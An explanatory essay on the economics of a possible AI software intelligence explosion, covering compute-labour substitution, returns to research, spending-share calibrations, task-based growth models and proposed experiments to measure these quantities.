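Past efficiency gains also overstate how often researchers make important discoveries. When a laboratory adopts the transformer and then trains ever larger models, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that growth in training runs alone improves the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A laboratory with fixed compute would lose this gain and would need a new discovery for every further improvement. Estimates of r that credit all of the past gain to research are therefore probably too high when applied to a software explosion.

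One reply is that researchers look for methods that suit the compute they have. Between 2012 and 2023 they could expect training runs to grow about fourfold a year, so they had little reason to seek methods that helped only small models. They would have good reason to do so if compute were fixed. They found the 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations largely while looking for something else, and millions of AI researchers trying to reduce the compute that small experiments need might do much better.

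There is some evidence that such methods exist. Forethought mentions a study which found that filtering out low-quality text before training helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A company scaling up would abandon filtering, while a laboratory with fixed compute might keep it. But many academic researchers have always had small budgets and good reasons to look for efficient small-scale methods, and their work is already part of the record that shows only a 20-fold gain.

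Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If a laboratory's fixed stock of chips is already very large by historical standards, a new method as important as the transformer would deliver its full benefit at once, rather than over years as training runs grow. Commenters on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* were similarly divided. One thought the study made a software explosion unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody knows what a third would do.

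Two past changes are too few to estimate how often AI researchers would find more. But they suggest that progress on fixed compute would be much less regular than the idea production equation assumes, with long periods of small gains between rare large ones. If so, the equation would poorly predict whether the next doubling comes sooner than the last, even if we knew φ, λ and σ.

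## Measuring spending shares instead of the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution matters most when the mix of compute and labour changes a lot. The effect of a small change today depends on the output elasticity of each input, which economists can estimate from a single year's budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Cunningham and colleagues both used these elasticities to judge whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

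### What a budget shows

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on experimental compute and $40 million on researchers. Then 1% more compute would cost $600,000, and 1% more labour would cost $400,000. If the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix, its last dollar adds the same research effort whichever input it buys, so 1% more compute must add 1.5 times as much effort as 1% more labour. If 1% more of both adds 1% to effort, compute contributes 0.6% and labour 0.4%, in proportion to their 60% and 40% shares of the budget.

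The general proof uses the same condition. A laboratory that minimises its costs buys each input until its price equals μ times the effort from one more unit, where μ is the cost of an extra unit of effort. Compute's share of spending is then

p_K K / (p_K K + p_L L) = K(∂F/∂K) / [K(∂F/∂K) + L(∂F/∂L)]

because μ cancels out. With constant returns to scale, the denominator on the right equals F, by a theorem of Euler's. That leaves (K/F)(∂F/∂K), which is the output elasticity of compute. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, assuming constant returns costs nothing here, because the exponent λ in the idea production equation can account for any diminishing returns to total effort.

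The proof doesn't use the CES formula or any value of σ, but it does require the laboratory to have bought as much of each input as it wanted. Suppose a laboratory can't get enough chips, and its last dollar of compute adds twice as much effort as its last dollar of labour. If it spends equally on both, compute's output elasticity is two thirds, although its share of spending is one half. Cunningham and colleagues reply that shares still show what a company believes about the value of its inputs. That is true when the company is free to choose, but a company that can't get more chips may value its inputs quite differently from how it divides its spending.

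### Ho and Whitfill's calculation

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, wanted to estimate the returns to research, r. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by their output elasticities, so

r = g_A / [S_K × g_K + (1 − S_K) × g_L]

where g stands for a growth rate and S_K is compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill took most of their inputs from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They measure growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 a year means a tripling.

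| Quantity | Value | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (g_K) | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| Staff (g_L) | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency (g_A) | 1.1 | 3-fold |
| Compute's share of spending (S_K) | 0.67 | |

Research effort therefore grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This is slightly below the threshold of 1 that applies when compute doesn't limit research.

If σ is 1 and compute is fixed, explosive growth requires r to be above 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 when compute's share, γ, is two thirds. Ho and Whitfill express the same condition by multiplying r by labour's share of one third. This gives effective returns of about 0.32, far below the required 1.

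Compute's share of spending is uncertain. OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries in 2024, which makes compute's share 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, included stock pay and used a broader definition of R&D. They used the middle of this range. But Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute, excluding the final training runs of released models. With salaries still at $700 million, compute's share would be 87%, or somewhat less with stock pay included.

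The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | r | Effective returns with fixed compute and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Compute share of 59% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Compute share of 75% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Compute share of 87% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Price of compute falls 30% a year | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The price of compute matters because Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for compute comes from OpenAI's spending. If each dollar bought more computing power every year, the quantity of compute grew faster than 3.7-fold and r is lower. The tenfold growth in efficiency is the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list.

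The compute share hardly affects r, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. It affects the effective returns far more, and they range from 0.12 to 0.40. None of these variations brings the effective returns close to 1, so the conclusion is fairly robust when σ is 1 and compute is fixed. It is much less clear whether r itself is above 1, since r would be exactly 1 if research effort had grown by 1.10 a year instead of 1.15.

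The calculation also assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Dropping this assumption removes the reduction to a third, but it also lowers the estimate of r. If better algorithms make each chip more useful for experiments, effective experimental compute has been growing by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year. Research effort then grew by about 1.9 a year, so r is 0.58, which is higher than 0.32 but still well below 1.

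### Counting papers instead

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r in a more traditional way, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. They counted papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in OpenAlex, a public database of research, and compared the growth in the number of papers with the growth in efficiency. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields. For language models, the whole 90% credible interval was above 1.

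For language models, r is just below 1 if research effort is measured by the budget, and clearly above 1 if it is measured by the number of papers. The main reason is that the number of papers grew more slowly than OpenAI's compute and staff. Efficiency tripled each year in both calculations, so slower growth in effort implies higher returns.

Leaving out compute has a similar effect. If we counted only OpenAI's staff, the same data would give an r of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Forethought took this approach in its article on automating AI R&D, which compared software progress with the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. A method like this attributes progress to researchers when it came from more experiments. It still gives the right r if papers or researchers grow as fast as total research effort, but at OpenAI, compute grew faster than staff.

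Company budgets also leave out research done elsewhere. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, where Ho and Whitfill think research effort has grown more slowly. Including that effort would raise r. Paper counts can miss relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", an idea from computer vision, but a count of language papers doesn't include the work behind it.

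The best data on software progress come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes to the program. Each test requires both an idea and the compute to try it, so this measure includes some of the contribution of experiments. For four other kinds of software, the paper uses the number of authors instead, and the median estimates are above 1, though not significantly so.

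With σ at 1 and compute at two thirds of spending, this disagreement doesn't change the outcome. Ho and Whitfill report that dividing by three puts all their estimates below 1, including those from paper counts. If σ were above 1, the reduction would shrink as AI labour grew, and whether r was 0.96 or 2 would matter a great deal.

### The effect of one more point of capability

Ho and Whitfill's calculation describes a laboratory where AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a slightly better model speeds up research now, while people still do much of the work. They argue that nobody understands how human researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute combine, but that the effect of a small improvement may still be measurable.

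They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index
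- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by one log unit, or about 2.7-fold.

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all roughly tripled each year. They estimated the number of points at about 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and training compute. This assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as the same proportional increase in training compute.

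The threshold for research effort is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One point on the index corresponds to about 15% higher algorithmic efficiency. With r at 1, research effort must rise in the same proportion as efficiency to keep progress steady. Progress accelerates if one more point raises research effort by more than 15%, and otherwise slows down if the rise is smaller, unless people add more staff or compute.

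The units of the index don't affect the result. If Epoch AI doubled every score, a given improvement in software would raise the score by twice as many points, but each point would add about half as much to research effort. But Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, so the 15% threshold may not apply exactly to new scores.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding tool Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI didn't speed up engineers at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold.

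The comparison depends heavily on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so an increase of 9% per point would be enough. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The fourfold speed-up

The figure of four comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four. However, the 16 points describe Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines one model's score with another's effect on productivity.

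It is also unclear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several things a fourfold productivity gain could mean. One is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This is a much weaker claim than that AI is as useful as working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, because people use AI for many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In the stronger sense, the post estimates a speed-up of only about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

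Other surveys also give smaller numbers. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects even these answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results were weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and wording.

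Even an accurate figure for productivity would overstate the effect on research effort, because making staff more productive doesn't give them more compute. Redwood Research assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with an output elasticity of 0.55 for labour, so a fourfold speed-up of labour makes research progress about 2.15 times as fast. The table shows how much research effort rises per point on the index under different assumptions. In the first column of results, research effort rises by as much as productivity, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

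| Speed-up of staff over 16 points | Output elasticity of 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.55 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use 9% as an upper estimate. The table suggests that the true average over this period was well below that, perhaps between 1% and 5%.

Anthropic's estimates imply an even lower output elasticity. It estimates that the fourfold speed-up makes overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need large tests, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times larger. If it takes a 40-fold speed-up, the output elasticity is about 0.19. Redwood Research's author is very sceptical of this and thinks a speed-up of about 5.3 would be enough. They may disagree partly because, again, people mean different things by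 productivity. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, although it probably has better data on this than anyone outside the company.

On the other hand, the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the condition depends on the effect of the next point, which is probably larger. Suppose the first eight points made staff only 1.3 times as productive, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold rise. Each of the last eight would then have raised productivity by 15%, which is right at the threshold. With an output elasticity of 0.55 for labour, research effort would still rise by only about 8% per point.

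*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises newer evidence from inside Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. This suggests that AI was substantially affecting research by then, but progress can double in speed without being able to sustain its own acceleration, especially while a company keeps adding chips. The finding is hard to turn into a percentage per point because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

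### An estimate from spending on AI labour

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of capabilities from budgets, without a survey. A laboratory can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a more capable one. If one more point on the index is worth as much as raising the number of copies by a fraction η, then each point raises research effort by η times the output elasticity of AI labour. For a cost-minimising laboratory, that elasticity equals the share of research spending that goes on inference.

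Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that η is between 0.15 and 0.3. If η is 0.3, inference would have to be about half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. If η is 0.15, even a laboratory spending its whole research budget on inference would fall just short. If inference accounted for 10% of spending, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, similar to many of the figures in the table.

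No laboratory has published this share. It is probably rising quickly, since OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to coding inference grew 100-fold. The estimates of η are also weak, because they combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and because newer models may gain much more from being smarter than from being more numerous.

### How the shares change as AI labour grows

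A spending share describes only the current mix of inputs. Suppose labour's share is one third and labour then grows while compute stays constant. In the CES formula, labour's output elasticity becomes

L^ρ / (L^ρ + 2)

where L is the amount of labour relative to the start. This is also labour's share of spending if the laboratory pays for each input according to what it adds.

| Amount of labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
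|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 17% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 7% | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 33% | 94% |

The laboratory's accounts are the same in the first row whatever σ is. But after a tenfold rise in labour, a further 1% adds 0.17% to research effort if σ is 0.71 and 0.61% if σ is 2. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls the decline when σ is 0.71 "endogenous dampening" and notes that a Cobb-Douglas function rules it out by assumption.

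Even if today's spending shares seem to support an acceleration, a low σ can therefore end it. A high σ can also start one that the shares seem to rule out. For example, if AI systems do all the research and r is 2, as it would be with tenfold annual growth in efficiency, effective returns start at 0.67. If σ is 2, they rise above 1 once labour has quadrupled.

This limits what we can conclude from calibrations like that of Cunningham and colleagues. They acknowledge that σ determines how quickly the effect of better models shrinks as experimental compute runs short. They recommend measuring the effect repeatedly, which would show whether it was growing or shrinking even if nobody knew why. They would also like companies to test the trade-off in randomised experiments.

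They might not give much warning, though. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. We would expect this if σ is 1 or more, but a low σ would also be hard to detect until AI had multiplied effective labour many times over.

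## Models of research and the economy built from tasks

The CES function describes how hard it is to replace compute with labour, but not why. Economists who study automation usually start from the separate tasks that make up the work, which in AI research include choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If better code can't make up for a missing experiment, the slowest task limits overall progress, and compute and labour are complements because the tasks they perform are complements.

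### From tasks to compute and labour

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, developed a task model that much of the later work builds on. Output combines a large number of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. If the economy spreads its capital K evenly over the automated tasks, each gets K/β, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) of labour. Leaving out general productivity, output is then

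Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function of capital and labour, with the same ρ as the tasks. So as long as β stays constant, the elasticity between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks.

The same step works for an AI laboratory. Suppose that running experiments makes up a share γ of research tasks and only experimental compute can do it, while people or AI systems do all the thinking. If every task gets the same amount of input at the start, and we measure K and L relative to their starting amounts, the formula becomes

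F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the usual CES function for research effort. The compute weight, γ, is now the share of research tasks that consist of running experiments.

The two elasticities differ once a laboratory can change how it does each task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that firms can also move tasks from people to machines, so capital is a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. A laboratory could likewise use old experiments to predict some results instead of running new experiments. However, *Comment on Barnett 2025*, an online reply to an article on AI and economic growth, argues that the overall elasticity falls if one input grows enormously, because production has many stages with different elasticities and the stages where that input can't replace anything else become more important.

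### Automating the remaining tasks

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Suppose 100 researchers at a laboratory do 100 equally important tasks. AI systems then take over some of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantities, and the researchers move to the tasks that remain. The table shows the laboratory's research effort as a multiple of its starting level.

| Tasks that AI systems do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
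|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99 | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

When AI systems do 90 of the 100 tasks, each remaining task has ten researchers instead of one, so research effort rises tenfold even if no task can replace another. At higher elasticities, the abundant output of the 90 automated tasks adds to this gain. If a share β of tasks is automated and the elasticity of substitution is σ, research effort is multiplied by (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)), which stays finite as long as people must do some of the tasks.

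Growth therefore depends on whether automation continues. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.5, a constant number of researchers eventually produces about 10% more research effort each year. A single wave of automation raises research effort once but, if φ is below 1, does not change the long-run growth rate.

Even superintelligence might not remove every weak link. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. Experiments could similarly limit AI research, at least until better software reduces the compute they need.

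### Where the value of 0.61 comes from

These models need a value for the elasticity between tasks to make predictions, but it is hard to observe. Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, *GATE* (2025), uses a ρ of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61. The figure comes from a 2019 study by Knoblach and others, which put the long-run elasticity between capital and labour in whole economies at 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends of this range to ρ and took the midpoint. (The exact midpoint is −0.69, which would make σ 0.59.) Users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2, but no value in that range makes the tasks substitutes.

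Other models of AI and growth use similar values. Tom Davidson used 0.67 in 2023, and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used 0.5 in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, these models also drew on studies of capital and labour. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence. Nobody has estimated how well AI labour can replace human researchers across research tasks, according to the paper's appendix.

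Taken alone, capital-labour studies arguably support a lower number. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the figure Gechert and colleagues reached after correcting the published estimates. They also treat any capital-labour elasticity as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because it includes the effect of moving tasks from people to machines.

### Two conditions for an explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, applies the task model to AI research and adopts GATE's 0.61. In the model, AI systems can do some research tasks, only people can do the rest, and the numbers of human researchers and chips are constant. Better AI technology improves research by raising efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on tasks that AI systems already handle, and capability, the share of tasks that they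 can handle.

In this model, "compute" means the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu would count both the AI systems and the people as labour, so σ here describes how well AI labour can replace human labour when the two do different tasks.

A software intelligence explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do more and more work on the tasks they can already do, but the tasks that only people can do cap research effort. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, and research effort can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI systems.

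Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as returns to research, each of which must be above 1:

efficiency return = g_E / g_R

capability return = g_C / [(1 − σ) × g_R]

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_C is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research input. The factor 1/(1 − σ) is the exponent in the ceiling on research effort. Halving the human-only share doubles the ceiling if σ is 0 and multiplies it by 5.9 if σ is 0.61.

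The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.86 in natural logarithms), and efficiency about 2.5-fold (0.92). The efficiency return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough for an explosion.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. The lengths of the tasks in METR's tests suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Better software alone would then reduce the human-only share by 69% a year, which makes g_C about 1.16 and the capability return about 3.45.

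To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability return was above 1, so slow efficiency progress prevented an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the choice of ranges and on weak data.

### Why σ hardly affects the result

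Learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in these simulations, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. σ matters little because the formula for the efficiency return doesn't contain it, and the capability return is high enough at any σ that Tadepalli considers. The following table varies σ and keeps the other inputs at their central values.

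| σ | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| 0.61 | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 0.83 | 1.07 | 7.9 |

The capability return would be about 1.35 even if no task could replace another. The efficiency return is lower in every row, so it determines the outcome.

The elasticity matters more if AI systems are taking over research tasks more slowly than the 60% figure implies. That figure is based on only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all 27 tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return at σ = 0 is then 0.54, and σ must be above 0.46 for the return to exceed 1.

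The central estimate may be too high. When the gains from growing compute are included, it implies that the human-only share of research falls by 92% a year, which seems too fast. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, while real research often involves deciding what to work on and judging whether the result is any good. AI systems may therefore take over real research more slowly than their test results suggest.

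The efficiency return is even less certain. It depends on a growth rate of 0.92, which is a weighted average of four estimates. The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running models that reach a given score on a science test. The lowest, 0.09, counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to help equally at every scale of training. Used alone, the highest estimate would give an efficiency return of 1.4 and the lowest would give 0.1. In the simulations, none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

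### What happens when experiments are also a task

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges, so it doesn't test whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. The finding that σ explains only 2% of the uncertainty therefore doesn't mean that compute bottlenecks are unimportant.

Adding experiments to the model changes the role of σ. Suppose that running experiments makes up a tenth of all research tasks, that only experimental compute can do it, and that the amount of this compute is fixed. Even if AI systems did unlimited amounts of everything else, research effort could rise at most 37-fold if σ is 0.61, and 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3. If σ is below 1, an explosion would therefore need a third condition, that better software reduces the compute needed per experiment fast enough.

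Experimental compute does appear indirectly in one of Tadepalli's inputs. The central estimate of g_R counts only staff, but the upper end of its range, 1.15, also counts compute for experiments, using Ho and Whitfill's spending data. At that rate the efficiency return falls to 0.8. The capability return is still about 2.6 at σ = 0.61, but an explosion no longer occurs in the model. This is because the higher estimate attributes some of the past progress to experiments instead of staff, not because of a bottleneck.

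### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists use the same reasoning to predict how much AI will raise economic growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks AI could well raise US growth above the roughly 2% a year of the past 150 years, but expects weak links to delay this. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors per user than in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

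Jones and Tonetti turn this argument into numbers. They first ask what would happen if machines could do a fixed set of tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same formula as the ceiling on research effort with fixed compute, with 1 − s in place of γ. The next table applies it to software (about 2% of US GDP), all cognitive work that a person could do remotely (a third, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate), and 95% of the economy.

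| Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 110 | 8,000 |

Unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, but would nearly double it at GATE's 0.61.

These results understate the long-run effect because the set of automated tasks never changes. Unlimited software would surely help people automate other work. In their own history of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing kinds of machine had kept improving, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. They used an AI system, OpenAI's Deep Research, to judge which tasks businesses had automated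 in each decade, so the exact percentage is doubtful. If the true rate of automation was half what Deep Research reported, their method could no longer show that automation caused most of the growth.

Jones and Tonetti also offer some direct evidence for a low elasticity. Computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though firms were using far more computing power. We would expect a falling share if σ is below 1 and computers keep getting cheaper. In Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies, by contrast, compute's share of research spending rose as chips got cheaper. Computing may be a much better substitute for other inputs in AI research than in the average business, or AI companies may have bought more of it for reasons unrelated to its price.

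### How fast the economy could accelerate

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation speeds up the search for new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

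Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a measure of feedback that they call Φ, which must be above 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ [g_P + x/(1 − σ)] / g_Y

Here g_P is the yearly improvement in people's productivity at a given task, which they set at 0.5%, and g_Y is the economy's growth rate, about 3%. Each year, machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks, where x is 1.7% in the historical scenario and 4% in the computer scenario. The factor 1/(1 − σ) appears for the same reason as in Tadepalli's capability return. The table shows the effect of changing only σ.

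| σ | Φ if AI continues the historical pattern | Φ if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 0.61 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

At the historical rate of automation, growth explodes only if σ is above about 0.32. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is below that threshold, and GATE's 0.61 is above it. This supports *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), which traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to the economists' belief in weak links. At the faster rate, growth explodes even at σ = 0, and σ mostly affects how long it takes.

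Other critics disagree about the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but predicts that automation will happen earlier than they assume and raise growth to at least 30%. Their model also assumes that researchers use the same mix of machines and labour as everyone else, so in the model AI can't automate research first. If AI companies automate their own research years before other firms automate theirs, the feedback could begin much sooner than the model allows.

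In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They disagree with people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10–15%. They argue that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich after 15 years, and 16.6% would make them ten times as rich. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

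Their argument lists five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast across the whole economy, automated R&D must produce an explosion in technology, there must be enough demand and investment, and cyberattacks must not destroy a lot of value. The remaining condition, which concerns substitution, is that people must keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. If σ is below 1, then as automated goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to things that machines can't easily supply, such as scarce materials or services that customers want from another person.

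Few of these obstacles exist inside an AI laboratory, which doesn't need customers for each intermediate result and can do most of its work on computers. Economic growth could therefore stay at 4% during a software intelligence explosion.

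## Experiments that trade compute against labour and judgement

The estimates so far come from factory data, company accounts and informed guesses. An AI laboratory could measure the elasticity more directly by giving some research teams more compute and others more labour, then comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments of this kind in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues still listed them among the missing data in September 2026. Some recent tests measure parts of the trade-off, but none assigns both inputs at random.

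### A randomised test

Suppose a laboratory has 40 teams working on similar problems and assigns each to one of four groups at random. The first group keeps its usual staff and compute, the second gets ten times the labour, the third gets ten times the compute, and the fourth gets ten times both. A few months later, the laboratory compares how much each group has improved its algorithms. Because all the teams have the same technology available, a change in technology can't be mistaken for a response to prices, as it can in company accounts.

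The laboratory needs the fourth group because progress depends on λ as well as σ. If ten times as much of both inputs makes a team only five times as fast, λ is about 0.7. Without that group, the laboratory could mistake duplicated work for a shortage of compute. The third group shows how much compute contributes by itself, which helps determine the compute weight, γ.

The increases also have to be large. With γ at one half and λ at 1, a team with 100 times the labour would work twice as fast if σ is 0.5, 10 times as fast if it is 1, and 30 times as fast if it is 2. Smaller increases give much more similar results across these values of σ. But no laboratory can hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even a modest version would be expensive.

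They suggest using AI labour instead. A laboratory could run one copy of a model on some problems and 100 copies on others, with the same compute for experiments. All the copies would have the same ability, whereas Whitfill and Wu had to treat a company's employees as interchangeable. However, the result would apply only to that model, and its copies would tend to have the same ideas.

Ho and Whitfill's version varies only compute, by giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. If the budgets covered a wide range, the results could show whether each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the last, as it would if compute and labour were complements. They also want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. They acknowledge that a full answer would require frontier-scale runs, which few organisations can afford.

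The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The three answers are enough to calculate γ, σ and λ, but small errors in them can change σ a lot. Suppose a manager expects 75% more progress from doubling both inputs, and the same smaller gain from doubling either one alone. Then σ is 0.45 if that smaller gain is 25%, 0.73 if it is 30%, and 1.7 if it is 35%. Few managers could reliably tell these cases apart. Questions about a 100-fold increase would separate them better, but no manager has experienced one.

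### Saving compute with better judgement

Researchers with good judgement can learn more from the same compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the judgement of 20 AI models with that of human experts on eight research tasks, including choosing training data and training small language models. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

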